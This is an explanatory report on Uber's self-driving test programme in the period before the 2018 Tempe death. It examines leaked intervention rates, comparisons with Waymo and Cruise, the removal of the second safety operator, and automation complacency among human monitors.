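# Uber's self-driving tests before the 2018 Tempe death: intervention rates and internal warnings

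## Uber's self-driving test programme and the crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber, the American ride-hailing company, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator behind the wheel, who was supposed to watch the road and take over when needed, did not do so in time. Over the previous year Uber's safety drivers had been taking control from the cars very often, and the company had cut the crew in each car from two to one. Five days before the crash a manager had written to executives that the software was dangerous. How well Uber could have judged the risk of a death from those signs depends on how the programme worked and what the company counted in its records.

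### The Advanced Technologies Group

Uber began in 2009 as a service that matched drivers with passengers. A rival with driverless cars could offer the same service without giving drivers a share of the fare. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, called self-driving cars an "existential threat", according to Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, a BuzzFeed News article of March 2017. In February 2015 Uber hired dozens of roboticists away from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. This effort grew into a division called the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), which had its headquarters in the same city.

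Eighteen months later ATG was carrying passengers in Pittsburgh, with a safety driver and a second employee in the front seats. A few weeks into that pilot, Anthony Levandowski, the programme's fourth head in less than two years, set a goal of running cars in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017. Engineers objected that the goal was too aggressive, and in December 2016 Uber instead began a San Francisco trial with a two-person crew in each car, as in Pittsburgh. One of the cars ran a red light on the first day. Uber had not obtained the proper permits and had to suspend the trial within the month. It sent some of the cars to Arizona.

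Arizona placed few requirements on companies testing self-driving cars. A 2015 executive order directed state agencies to support tests on public roads, and Arizona, unlike California, did not require companies to release data on how their cars performed.

ATG grew from 40 employees at its start to more than 1,000 by the time of the crash, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, one of the working papers behind its findings, lists five ATG locations: Pittsburgh and San Francisco for core development, Toronto for research, Detroit for work on the vehicles, and Tempe for road testing. Four of the five tested cars. The agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System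 and Pedestrian* (2019), lists five test locations, with Scottsdale, Arizona, in place of Detroit. The two lists are consistent if Scottsdale was a test area without an office of its own.

The Tempe centre housed 40 Volvo XC90 SUVs and employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Ten teams worked overlapping shifts, the earliest starting at 5 a.m. and the latest ending at 3.30 a.m. They drove mainly on an 11.2-mile loop through downtown Tempe, one of five test routes in the area. ATG's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times before the crash. The cars also picked up Uber customers until November 2017, when ATG ended the rides to concentrate on development and testing.

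### How the car and its operator shared control

A car's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives it. Uber's ADS was still in development, so its engineers expected it to make mistakes and put it on public roads partly to find them. The NTSB reasoned that the danger to other road users therefore depended on the safeguards around the system. The main safeguard in Tempe was the person in the driver's seat.

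The ADS worked only on routes that ATG had mapped. An employee first drove a sensor-equipped car along each route by hand to record its lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic signals. An operator could then switch the ADS on anywhere along the route by pulling up a red knob on the centre console and pressing a silver button behind it. The ADS then did all the driving, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights. ATG limited it to 45 mph and kept it off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but did not restrict driving at night.

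ATG's procedures required operators to monitor both the road and the ADS, and to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, a posture the company called hovering. Operators also had to report unusual events on a tablet mounted in the middle of the dashboard.

The operator could take control from the ADS at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing the red knob down. The ADS could also return control to the operator. When the car was about to leave the mapped area, the system sounded an alert, and if the operator did not respond, it sounded another and began to slow the car. After a sudden fault, such as a problem with data recording, the alert sounded only when the system switched off.

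A routine handover of this kind happened on the trip that ended in Herzberg's death. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted the operator that it was disengaging. She took the wheel three seconds later, noted the event on the tablet, and switched the ADS back on after another ten seconds. This handover worked because the ADS alerted her, but in an emergency the design relied on her to notice, without an alert, any hazard that the ADS had misjudged.

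### Interventions, near misses and precursors

Uber's internal reports counted interventions, or times when an operator took control from the automated driving system (ADS). Regulators and rival companies use the term "disengagement", which in its broadest sense means any switch from automated to manual driving, whether the person or the system starts it. Companies differ over which switches they count. According to International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, Uber's figures left out accidental disengagements and those at the end of a journey. But Uber told BuzzFeed News that its disengagements could include a return of control towards the end of a trip. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, left most of its disengagements out of its report to California because it considered them routine.

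Many takeovers are harmless, as when an operator steps in because lane markings are unclear or out of caution. Uber therefore kept a separate count of critical interventions, which it classed as those that avoided likely harm or damage, with a $5,000 threshold for property damage. The tablet in the 2018 cars let operators make a similar distinction. For ten seconds after a takeover, it displayed a "Critical" icon for potentially hazardous situations and an "Autonomy" icon for nonhazardous ones, usually odd behaviour by the ADS.

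A near miss is a narrowly avoided collision. It often coincides with a critical intervention, as when an operator brakes just short of a cyclist, but it can also happen without one, as when the cyclist swerves while the operator is looking elsewhere. ATG instructed operators to log near misses on the tablet. This record was meant to help supervise the operators, but it depended in part on their attention, since an operator who did not notice a near miss could not report it.

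A precursor is an earlier, less harmful event or condition that shares a cause with a later serious accident. For example, if the ADS fails to slow for someone crossing away from a crosswalk and the operator stops the car in time, nobody is hurt, but the same failure could kill someone when the operator is distracted. By contrast, if another driver runs into the back of a test car waiting at a light, the crash causes damage but is little evidence of whether the ADS can cope with a person crossing the road. A lasting condition can also be a precursor, such as a supervisor's habit of not checking whether operators use their phones.

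### The crash of 18 March 2018

At 9.58 p.m. on a Sunday, one of ATG's Volvos was on its second lap of the Tempe loop, heading north on Mill Avenue. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes. Herzberg, 49, was pushing her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The operator, a 44-year-old woman alone in the car, had spent much of the trip glancing down at the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The operator was not injured.

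The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little about automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely because it usually works. The agency attributed these failures to ATG's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as contributing factors.

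The main dates run as follows:

- 16 March 2017: BuzzFeed News and the technology site Recode publish leaked internal figures, as Axios' *Hot in Silicon Valley* (2017) noted the next day. In Arizona the cars were covering about a mile between interventions.
- September–October 2017: ATG removes the event tagger, the second person in the car, who logged unusual events from the passenger seat. One operator takes on both jobs.
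- 13 March 2018: Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, emails the division's head and other executives and lawyers with warnings about safety.
- 18 March 2018: The crash kills Elaine Herzberg. ATG halts all road testing.
- 23 March 2018: The New York Times reports on ATG's troubles before the crash. According to Wakabayshi (2018), in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, the company was having difficulty reaching a target of 13 miles per intervention.
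- 10 December 2018: The technology news site The Information publishes Miller's email.
- 19 November 2019: The NTSB adopts its final report.

Outsiders could thus read about the intervention rate a year before the crash. The email reached them almost nine months after it.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

The strongest evidence comes from the NTSB's final report and its docket, the public file of supporting documents. Investigators had the car's own data, video from inside and outside the cabin, phone records and interviews, and could check one against another. For example, the operator told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But records showed that her phone had been streaming throughout the trip, and the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

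The same documents are weaker evidence about ATG's everyday management, because much of that information came from ATG itself. The company said that managers checked videos of operators at random, but it could not document how often. Uber's head of system safety also belonged to the group that compiled the operations report. This does not make the NTSB's account of the company unreliable, but statements that rest only on ATG's word deserve more caution than those that rest on recordings. The NTSB investigates to find causes and prevent further accidents, and does not assign blame or legal liability.

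ATG's staff produced the leaked company documents for internal use, before there was a crash to explain, and two newsrooms obtained figures that broadly agree. Anand reported takeovers about once per mile in early March 2017, and *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) relayed Recode's figure of 0.8 miles between takeovers, also from leaked documents. The leaked figures lack context. Uber declined to tell BuzzFeed News how many miles its Arizona cars had driven that week, and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the US Department of Transportation on automation, cautioned against drawing conclusions about the programme from a single week.

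The New York Times quoted a leaked company document that put more than 150 autonomous cars on roads in the Phoenix area, according to text reproduced on a Dailymotion page. The NTSB's figure for the Tempe garage was 40. The larger figure may cover other sites or an earlier fleet, so the NTSB's count is safer to use for Tempe at the time of the crash.

Miller's email, which The Information published in full, is strong evidence of what ATG's leaders had been told and when. He sent it before the crash, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. It is weaker evidence that each of his claims was correct. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) describes the warnings and who received them, and Fortune (2018) reported that the outlet had verified the claims with current and former employees, but neither is an independent check of ATG's incident records.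 Miller left Uber in the same month he wrote the email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

Anonymous employees are the weakest source when nothing else supports them, because readers cannot judge what they saw or why they spoke. The New York Times relied on two people familiar with ATG's Phoenix operations and on 100 pages of company documents. It reported that Uber had moved to a single operator despite some employees' safety concerns, a claim Fortune (2018) summarised the next day. The NTSB later confirmed the move and its timing, but the newspaper's sources remain the main evidence for the employees' objections.

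## How often safety drivers had to take over

ATG's staff summarized the cars' performance each week with three averages: miles per intervention, miles per critical intervention and miles per "bad experience". A longer distance meant a better result. Most of the published figures come from two leaks, in March 2017 and March 2018. Several news outlets misreported them by confusing one average with another or mistaking a target for a result.

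### Uber's three measures

Miles per intervention was the average distance a car drove itself before the operator took over for any reason, according to Recode as quoted by PJ Media (2017). Operators took over because of unclear lane markings, according to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car tests aren't going as well as planned* (2017), and because of bad weather. The average excluded accidental disengagements and apparently those at the end of a route. It probably also excluded "early takeovers", a term used in SiliconANGLE's *Leaked documents show Uber’s self-driving car fleet is prone to accidents* (2017). That article lists all three groups as things operators stepped in to prevent, which makes little sense for the end of a route, so it appears to have misreported Recode's list of exclusions. It does not define an early takeover. If the term meant stepping in before the car had done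 anything wrong, operators took over more often than the average implies.

Miles per critical intervention counted only takeovers that Uber classed as avoiding likely harm. Anand described the category as including both cases in which the operator took over to avoid a probable crash and cases in which the ADS handed back control, so some failures that the ADS itself detected also counted as critical. Under either definition, the label depended on someone's judgement of what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened.

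A "bad experience" was an event such as hard braking or a forceful jerk that might startle a passenger. The measure tracked comfort, which is not always a sign of safety. Braking hard for a real hazard counted as a bad experience, even though a car that failed to notice the hazard might ride smoothly until it crashed. The measure also left out any discomfort that the operator prevented by taking over.

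Comparing the averages gives some idea of why operators intervened. On Scottsdale Road, a straight, multi-lane, 24-mile test route in Arizona, Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles per intervention and 2 miles per bad experience in the week of 5 March 2017. Operators therefore took over about three times for every bad experience. On a loop at Arizona State University the averages were 1.3 and 7 miles, or more than five takeovers for every bad experience. Most takeovers in Arizona must have happened without a jolt that anyone recorded, either because the operator acted early or because the problem was something milder, such as a navigation error. This fits the view of Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor whom Anand consulted, that safety drivers seemed to intervene regularly out of caution even when no accident was imminent. (International Business Times described the 2-mile figure for Scottsdale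 Road as the distance between more serious interventions, but Anand's account makes clear that it refers to bad experiences.)

### The leaked figures of March 2017

In the week ending 8 March 2017, Uber's 43 active cars drove themselves 20,354 miles and averaged 0.8 miles per intervention, according to Recode's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Nowhere Close to Having a Fully Autonomous Vehicle* (2017). Those miles included about 930 customer rides in Pittsburgh and about 150 in Phoenix. The average had been 0.9 miles in late January. It rose to one mile in February, fell to 0.71 and then recovered to 0.8, so the software showed no clear progress on this measure over about six weeks.

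Dividing the week's mileage by the average of 0.8 miles per intervention gives about 25,000 interventions, or nearly 600 per car and about 85 per car per day. Because 0.8 is rounded, the true total could be anywhere from about 24,000 to 27,000. For January, when the fleet covered about 5,000 miles a week, the same calculation gives about 5,600. The average had hardly changed since then, but the weekly total was four to five times as high because Uber had doubled the number of cars and was driving each one further.

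Critical interventions that week were 196 miles apart on average, which most reports rounded to 200. Dividing the mileage by 196 gives about 104 critical interventions, or roughly one in every 245 takeovers. The 200 is a distance in miles, and reading it as a count of events would double the number of dangerous situations and put them about 100 miles apart. International Business Times listed it in a series of weekly distances, and Morris also reported that drivers had to prevent a serious accident once every 200 miles. Anand's separate document is compatible with this, since the cars on the university loop drove 449 miles that week without a critical intervention. At one per 196 miles, operators would have made two or three in that distance on average, so a week with none would not be very surprising. It would be rare at one per 100 miles, when the average would be four or five. However,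 one loop is a small sample and may have been easier than the rest of the network.

The average distance between critical interventions varied erratically. It was 125 miles in early February, then 50, 160, 115 and finally 196. The fleet drove about 18,000 miles a week in February, so 125 miles corresponds to about 144 critical interventions a week and 50 miles to about 360. A weekly count of 144 would typically vary by about 12 through chance alone, so a jump to 360 must have had another cause, perhaps a change in the software, the routes or the way staff classified events. The later figures included a fall from 160 to 115, although SiliconANGLE described them as a steady climb from 50 to 100 to 150 to 200.

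The two leaked documents may not cover exactly the same week, since BuzzFeed News gave the week of 5 March and Recode the week ending 8 March. Even so, Recode's average for all sites, 0.8 miles per intervention, falls between the figures for the two Arizona routes, which were 0.67 miles on Scottsdale Road and 1.3 miles on the university loop. Anand converted the two Arizona distances into a single rate of 1.49 interventions per mile, but that rate is correct only for Scottsdale Road. The rate on the university loop was about 0.77 per mile.

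The internal report on Arizona recorded a 15 per cent rise in miles per intervention on the university loop in a week, and a 22 per cent rise in miles per bad experience. Uber's staff called the overall passenger experience "not great" but better than in the week before, when there had been one "harmful" incident, meaning one that might have injured someone. Walker Smith told Anand that the company would need to get far better results consistently before it could remove the safety drivers. He also doubted that the rate of bad experiences compared well with human driving, since people rarely have a viscerally bad experience in a ten-mile drive.

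Reporters who rode in Uber's cars in Pittsburgh in 2016 also saw operators intervene every few miles, according to Sherman (2018), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing*. A handful of press rides is poor evidence for an exact rate, but it does show that passengers could see frequent takeovers months before the leak.

### The 13-mile target and the "one to three miles"

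A year after the first leak, the New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention. The target was modest, since 13 miles is slightly more than one 11.2-mile lap of the Tempe loop. 12 News relayed that the cars had trouble in construction zones and beside tall vehicles, both common on city streets. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* described the vehicles as big rigs.

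Some later accounts reported the 13-mile target as the cars' actual performance. Cheddar, for instance, said the cars could go just 13 miles before requiring human intervention. The cars' average was below 13 miles, but the accounts of the leaked documents do not give the exact figure.

A lower figure appeared in December 2018, when The Information published an email that Robbie Miller had sent to Uber executives five days before the crash. The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018) said that operators reportedly had to take control once every one to three miles. Smart Cities Dive attributed this figure to Miller, but it probably does not come from his email. The Verge credited the email with the accident figures but gave the takeover rate separately. Gizmodo Australia quoted long passages of the email, including Miller's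 complaint about how often the cars hit things, and none of them contains a takeover rate. The figure most likely comes from The Information's other reporting for the story, which included interviews with 15 former and five current Uber employees. It is unknown which of them supplied the figure or what period it covers. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than the leaked documents, and its source is too uncertain to cite it as something Miller told the executives.

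The two reports are consistent, since a fleet averaging one to three miles per intervention would miss a target of 13. But "struggling to meet" a target suggests a smaller miss, and different definitions could explain the gap. ATG may have set the target for a narrower class of interventions than the lower figure included. The target applied to Arizona, while the lower figure may have covered every test site. Neither figure came with a published definition, so these explanations remain guesses.

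There is better evidence that the takeover rate depended on which operators were driving. According to Jalopnik's summary of the New York Times report, Uber had two groups of test drivers in the Phoenix area. One group tested the cars in "stress" situations that would have ended in a crash if nobody had intervened. The other picked up customers, and Uber encouraged these drivers to take control to prevent small discomforts such as a sharp turn or hard braking. With the same software, drivers in the second group would take over after short distances, while drivers who waited for real danger would go much farther between takeovers on an easy road. Uber later merged the groups and stopped carrying customers in November 2017. Either change could have lengthened the average distance between takeovers without any improvement in the software.

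In early 2018, Uber's cars were therefore driving fewer than 13 miles per intervention and, if The Information's figure is right, between one and three. Even one mile would be an improvement on the 0.8 miles of March 2017. But the cars were also covering more distance. According to The Verge, Uber announced in December 2017 that they had driven 2 million miles, 100 days after passing the first million. That is an average of about 70,000 miles a week, more than three times the figure for March 2017. At one to three miles per intervention, operators would have taken over between 23,000 and 70,000 times a week. Even if the software had improved threefold, they would have taken over about as many times a week as they did a year earlier.

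These accounts don't include a comparable figure for critical interventions in 2018, which would be the more useful of the two. With the larger mileage, critical interventions would have stayed at about 100 a week only if the distance between them had grown from 196 miles to nearly 700.

### The comparison with Waymo and Cruise

Both leaks prompted comparisons with Waymo and with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. California required companies testing there to report their disengagements each year, so figures for Waymo and Cruise were public. Uber had not tested in California long enough to be required to file a report. IBTimes UK's *Alphabet's Waymo '5,000 times better' than Uber at autonomous driving, statistics show* attributed Uber's figure to the California regulator, but it came from one of the leaks.

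| Company | Period and place | Events counted | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Week ending 8 March 2017, all sites | Interventions, with some exclusions | 0.8 |
| Uber | Week ending 8 March 2017, all sites | Critical interventions | 196 |
| Uber | March 2018, Arizona | Interventions | Below the target of 13 |
| Waymo | December 2015 to November 2016, California | Disengagements, without routine ones | About 5,100 |
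| Waymo | 2017, California | Reported disengagements | About 5,600 |
| Cruise | 2016, California | Total disengagements | About 54 |
| Cruise | 2017, California | Safety-related disengagements | About 1,250 |

Uber and Waymo counted different things, so the ratios of Waymo's miles per takeover to Uber's (more than 6,000 in the first comparison and at least 430 in the second) are not meaningful. Waymo reported 124 disengagements over 636,000 miles, leaving out routine ones that it said numbered "in the many thousands" a year. Uber's figure of 0.8 miles per takeover included most of its routine takeovers.

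In a fairer comparison, between Waymo's reported disengagements and Uber's critical interventions, Waymo's cars went about 26 times as far between events. That probably understates the gap, since Waymo's reports were not limited to events involving a likely collision or $5,000 of damage. The same method puts Uber, at 196 miles, ahead of Cruise's 54 miles for 2016, but this comparison favors Uber. Morris described Cruise's figure as covering all its disengagements, most of which would presumably not have met Uber's test for a critical intervention.

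With routine takeovers included, Waymo would have needed about 795,000 disengagements in the year to match Uber's average of one every 0.8 miles, far more than "many thousands" suggests. Even if the phrase meant as many as 50,000, Waymo's cars would have averaged nearly 13 miles between disengagements of any kind. That is about 16 times Uber's distance and close to the target that Uber was missing in Arizona more than a year later.

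Morris also objected that Uber logged many of its miles in urban Pittsburgh, which is arguably harder to drive in than a Californian highway. Harder roads surely explain some of the difference between the companies, but they cannot explain all of it, because Uber's cars also needed frequent takeovers in Arizona. On Scottsdale Road, which is straight, operators took over more often than the average for the whole fleet, and even on the university loop the cars went only 1.3 miles between takeovers. By March 2018 Waymo was also testing cars without safety drivers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in the same metropolitan area where Uber's cars could not reliably go 13 miles without a takeover.

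Different reporting rules also affect the comparison. Waymo and Cruise prepared their figures for a regulator and the public, and had some reason to classify events favourably, while ATG's staff prepared theirs for colleagues. Arizona had no disclosure rule, so the companies could not be compared on the same roads, as Timothy Lee of Ars Technica pointed out in an article that The Lowdown Blog (2018) reposted.

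The comparison with Cruise is the least reliable. Cruise's average distance between disengagements grew 23-fold, from about 54 miles in 2016 to about 1,250 in 2017. Some of this increase may reflect a narrower count, since Lee described the 2017 figure as covering only safety-related disengagements. In 2018 The Information reported, from interviews and internal data, that Cruise's cars frequently swerved and hesitated. A car can do both without causing a reportable disengagement, so the 1,250-mile figure is weak evidence that Cruise's cars drove well in cities.

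Even allowing for these objections, Uber lagged behind Waymo, but by a factor of perhaps ten to a few dozen, not thousands. The gap between Uber and Cruise is too uncertain to estimate. For people on the road in Tempe, Uber's standing against its competitors mattered less than its own number of critical interventions. By the company's own classification, its operators were preventing likely harm about 100 times a week in March 2017.

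### What a disengagement rate can and cannot measure

Developers track takeovers because they happen much more often than crashes, which are a more direct measure of safety. Waymo now publishes its own crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers, which for Phoenix is 2.04 crashes with injuries per million miles. Uber's fleet drove 20,354 miles in one week, and its operators intervened about 25,000 times. A fleet that drove that far every week and crashed at the benchmark rate would have a crash with injuries about once every 24 weeks, which is too seldom for engineers to judge the previous week's software. If a company keeps its definition of a takeover, its routes and its instructions to operators constant, a change in the takeover rate can show within days whether a new version of the software is better or worse.

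A company seldom keeps all of these factors constant, and they hardly ever match between companies. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because teams report different things and some disengagements matter far more than others. A company can also improve its figure by telling operators to take over less readily or by choosing easier roads, which is more tempting when managers want good numbers.

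Recent figures have the same weaknesses. According to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, Nuro, now Uber's robotaxi partner, could not go 700 miles without human intervention in California in 2025, while Waymo's cars went nearly 20,000 miles between disengagements and those of Zoox, another robotaxi company, went 60,000. The campaign group was criticising a ballot measure backed by Uber, and it used the figures to argue that Nuro was unready. Nuro's distance is more than 50 times Uber's 2018 target in Arizona, which gives some sense of how far the industry has progressed. But the other two figures don't show that Zoox's cars are three times as safe as Waymo's. Waymo bases its safety claims on crashes, reporting 0.74 crashes with injuries per million miles across its service areas, against a human benchmark of 3.97. These are the company's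 own figures, and it could calculate them only after driving many millions of miles.

Total mileage is no substitute for either measure, though companies have often advertised it on the assumption that software improves as the miles add up. Miller later argued that focusing on how many miles a fleet covers does little except reduce public safety, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). When a company drives an immature system more, its operators have to take over more often.

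A run of miles without any intervention also proves little. In October 2016 Otto, Uber's self-driving truck division, completed five consecutive test runs in Colorado, totalling 625 miles, without a driver intervening. It then sent the truck down the same highway with nobody in the driver's seat. Steven Shladover, who chaired a federal research committee on vehicle automation, told Anand that the testing "tells nothing about whether the system is safe", because crashes happen when another driver does something stupid, and that may not occur in a few hundred hours of driving. Even if the truck needed an intervention once every 210 miles on average, it would have had about a 5 per cent chance of completing 625 miles without one.

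The measure's most serious flaw is that it counts only the dangers that operators caught. The harm a test fleet does depends on how often the ADS gets into dangerous situations, multiplied by the share of those situations in which the operator fails to rescue it. The count of critical interventions is a fair estimate of the first quantity as long as operators miss very few such situations, but it doesn't measure the second. If Uber's operators faced about 104 critical situations a week, as in March 2017, and caught 99.9 per cent of them, they would miss about one every ten weeks. If they caught 99 per cent, they would miss about one a week. Not every miss would injure somebody, since the category included damage to property and another road user might get out of the way. The fleet's record would still depend heavily on the operators' attention, which may decline as takeovers become rarer.

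The intervention rate also improves when an operator fails to react to a hazard, because no intervention is counted. If no collision follows, the car records more miles without a takeover. In Tempe, the automated driving system drove the last 19 minutes before the crash without an intervention.

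## The removal of the second operator and the supervision of the one who remained

In the autumn of 2017, ATG cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one, which made the remaining operator's attention even more important. That person had to watch the road, watch the ADS and record what happened, and ATG rarely checked whether they were paying attention.

### Two jobs become one

In June 2017, when ATG hired the operator later involved in the crash, its rules required two people in every car under test. ATG trained its operators for both seats and called the jobs pilot and co-pilot. The pilot sat behind the wheel and had to take over if the car ran a red light, drifted into another lane, left its planned route or did anything else unsafe. The co-pilot, or event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted odd behaviour by the ADS and unusual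 events in the street.

According to the NTSB's operations report, the co-pilot was also responsible for spotting abnormal driving, calling out road signs, helping to navigate and keeping in touch with the operations centre. The job involved watching the road as well as writing, because the co-pilot had to see the signs to call them out.

ATG phased out the co-pilot in September and October 2017, after fitting the cars with the dashboard tablet. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only notes that took one or two touches. An operator could mark an event outside the car, an unusual action by the ADS or a problem with equipment in the cabin. ATG told operators to do this as soon as they safely could and to leave the full report of a takeover until they had pulled over or finished the route. The operator in the Tempe crash had started as an event tagger. ATG moved her to solo driving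 on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

ATG told the NTSB that it removed the second operator because the tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do, and because smaller crews let the company run more cars. With one operator per car instead of two, running all 40 Tempe cars at once takes 40 people rather than 80. The changeover overlapped with the 100 days in which the fleet drove its second million miles.

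An Uber spokesperson gave CityLab (2018) a slightly different account, saying tests had shown that the company could annotate each intervention from the car's logs after the car returned to base, so nobody needed to do it on the road. The two explanations are compatible if the driver's brief tags told staff at base where in the logs to look. But both cover only the note-taking, and Uber doesn't describe in either one any assessment of what the second person had contributed to safety.

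### The objections and Uber's reply

ATG employees told managers they were worried that working alone would make it harder to stay alert during hours of monotonous driving, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn’t Be In the Driverless Car Business*. Miller's March 2018 email also called for two operators in each car.

Two former operators told CityLab in the days after the crash that Uber had removed the second operator too early. Ryan Kelley, who had joined the programme in Pittsburgh in February 2017, said that co-pilots kept the driver company and watched the sidewalks for anyone about to dart into traffic. The other man, who had worked in Tempe, spoke anonymously. Uber had dismissed both of them earlier that year, Kelley for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputes, and the Tempe operator for using his phone while the car was moving. They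 had reasons to criticise the company and spoke with hindsight, but both also put much of the blame for the crash on the car's operator, and employees had reportedly made the same complaint about Uber before the crash.

Uber replied that the second person had been there only to take notes, and that the person behind the wheel had always been responsible for keeping the car safe. This is hard to reconcile with the co-pilot duties in the operations report. It also doesn't address the objection, which was about what a second person did in practice, regardless of who was formally responsible. Uber had earlier been quick to blame a safety driver when its cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, but it emerged two months later that the ADS had been at fault (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*).

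### Why a better system is harder to watch

Decades of research on automation complacency supported the employees' worry about alertness. A NASA report that the NTSB quotes defines complacency as self-satisfaction that can lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An operator can become complacent without being lazy or badly trained, because after hundreds of uneventful miles, the assumption that the next will be uneventful is nearly always correct.

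Researchers have found the effect in very different kinds of work. The NTSB cites a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who observed it in people monitoring a simulation of several industrial systems at once, and a 2001 study by Metzger and Parasuraman on air traffic control. It also cites two sources from outside the laboratory, a review of aviation crashes and its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground. Complacency is worse when the task is complex and when the system seldom fails, since people are poorer at detecting rare failures.

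Both factors were getting worse at ATG, which was trying to make takeovers rarer and had given the driver more to do by merging the two jobs.

In March 2017, Uber's cars needed a takeover every 0.8 miles, and the target for 2018 was 13 miles. At the average speed the cars probably drove in Tempe, about 19 mph including stops, that change would lengthen the time between takeovers from about two and a half minutes to about 40. The speed estimate comes from the record of the operator in the crash, who had driven the 11.2-mile loop 73 times. Those laps made up 18 per cent of her 234 hours at the wheel, or about 35 minutes each.

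An operator who has to act every 40 minutes, instead of every two, can watch most of a television episode between interventions, and on most days nothing will go wrong. Dangerous situations were rarer still. In March 2017 there were 196 miles between critical interventions, which would take about ten hours to drive at 19 mph.

The anonymous Tempe operator told CityLab that an hour or two could pass without a takeover. "You think, maybe I could take my eyes off the road", he said. His account suggests that the cars drove better on the Tempe loop than they did on average. If they had needed a takeover every three miles, at random, only about one hour in 600 would have passed without one. At one every 13 miles, the figure would be more than one hour in five. He may also have remembered the quiet hours best. Either way, he described a car that felt reliable at a time when the company was still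 missing its own target.

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who tests automated vehicles, gave CityLab an example of the opposite effect. An early form of adaptive cruise control could detect only moving objects, so drivers kept watching the road because they knew they had to look out for stopped cars. Gerdes said the older systems were safer in this respect because they weren't as good.

Better software can therefore increase the number of dangerous situations that nobody catches. Suppose a fleet meets 100 critical situations a week and its operators miss 1 per cent of them, or one a week. If new software halves the number of situations but the operators become less attentive and miss 3 per cent, they miss an average of 1.5 a week. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for Uber. The example shows why a company needs to strengthen its supervision of operators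 as its software improves.

John Leonard, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the idea of a reliable human backup "a fallacy" the year before the crash. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University was less pessimistic. He saw no way to develop the technology without people behind the wheel, and suggested cameras that check in real time whether the operator's eyes are on the road.

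The NTSB had already recommended such a remedy in 2017, the year ATG cut its crews. After a May 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a driver had relied too heavily on a partly automated car, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when drivers are not engaged and alert them. The recommendation covered cars sold to the public and did not bind ATG, but it addressed the same weakness.

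### Training and shifts

ATG's main defences against inattention were its training and its rules. The training lasted at least three weeks. New operators spent three days in a classroom and two getting used to the car. They then practised on a closed course with obstacles that included motorised pedestrian dummies, some of them jaywalking. They had to pass a written test and a driving test before driving on public roads with a mentor, who decided whether they were ready. ATG designed the hovering posture partly to keep operators vigilant.

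Miller wrote in the email, quoted by Fortune, that several drivers "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained". The record of the operator in the crash provides limited support for this. She had two speeding violations in the three years before ATG hired her, and the company accepted up to three minor ones. She completed the training, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge or experience as a factor in the crash. ATG's policy also required a drug test before employment, but only people who had started by May 2017 took one, and she started a month later. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or alcohol had impaired her, so the missing test is more relevant to how ATG applied its policies than to the cause of the crash.

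Eight of the ten Tempe teams worked eight and a half hours a day, five days a week, and the other two worked ten and a half hours a day, four days a week. The operator had asked for one of the longer shifts, which ran from 4 p.m. to 2.30 a.m. with a half-hour break and two ten-minute breaks. ATG allowed up to ten hours of driving and required a break of at least 20 minutes after four and a half hours without one. It had no fatigue policy beyond a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being punished.

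Kelley told CityLab that some managers had pressed him to skip breaks and cover more distance, though Uber never gave operators mileage goals. Uber said operators could rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed to. Both former operators described the work as exhausting and said they repeated the same loop for hours with nobody to talk to. Kelley said he sometimes did not trust himself in the car late in his night shifts.

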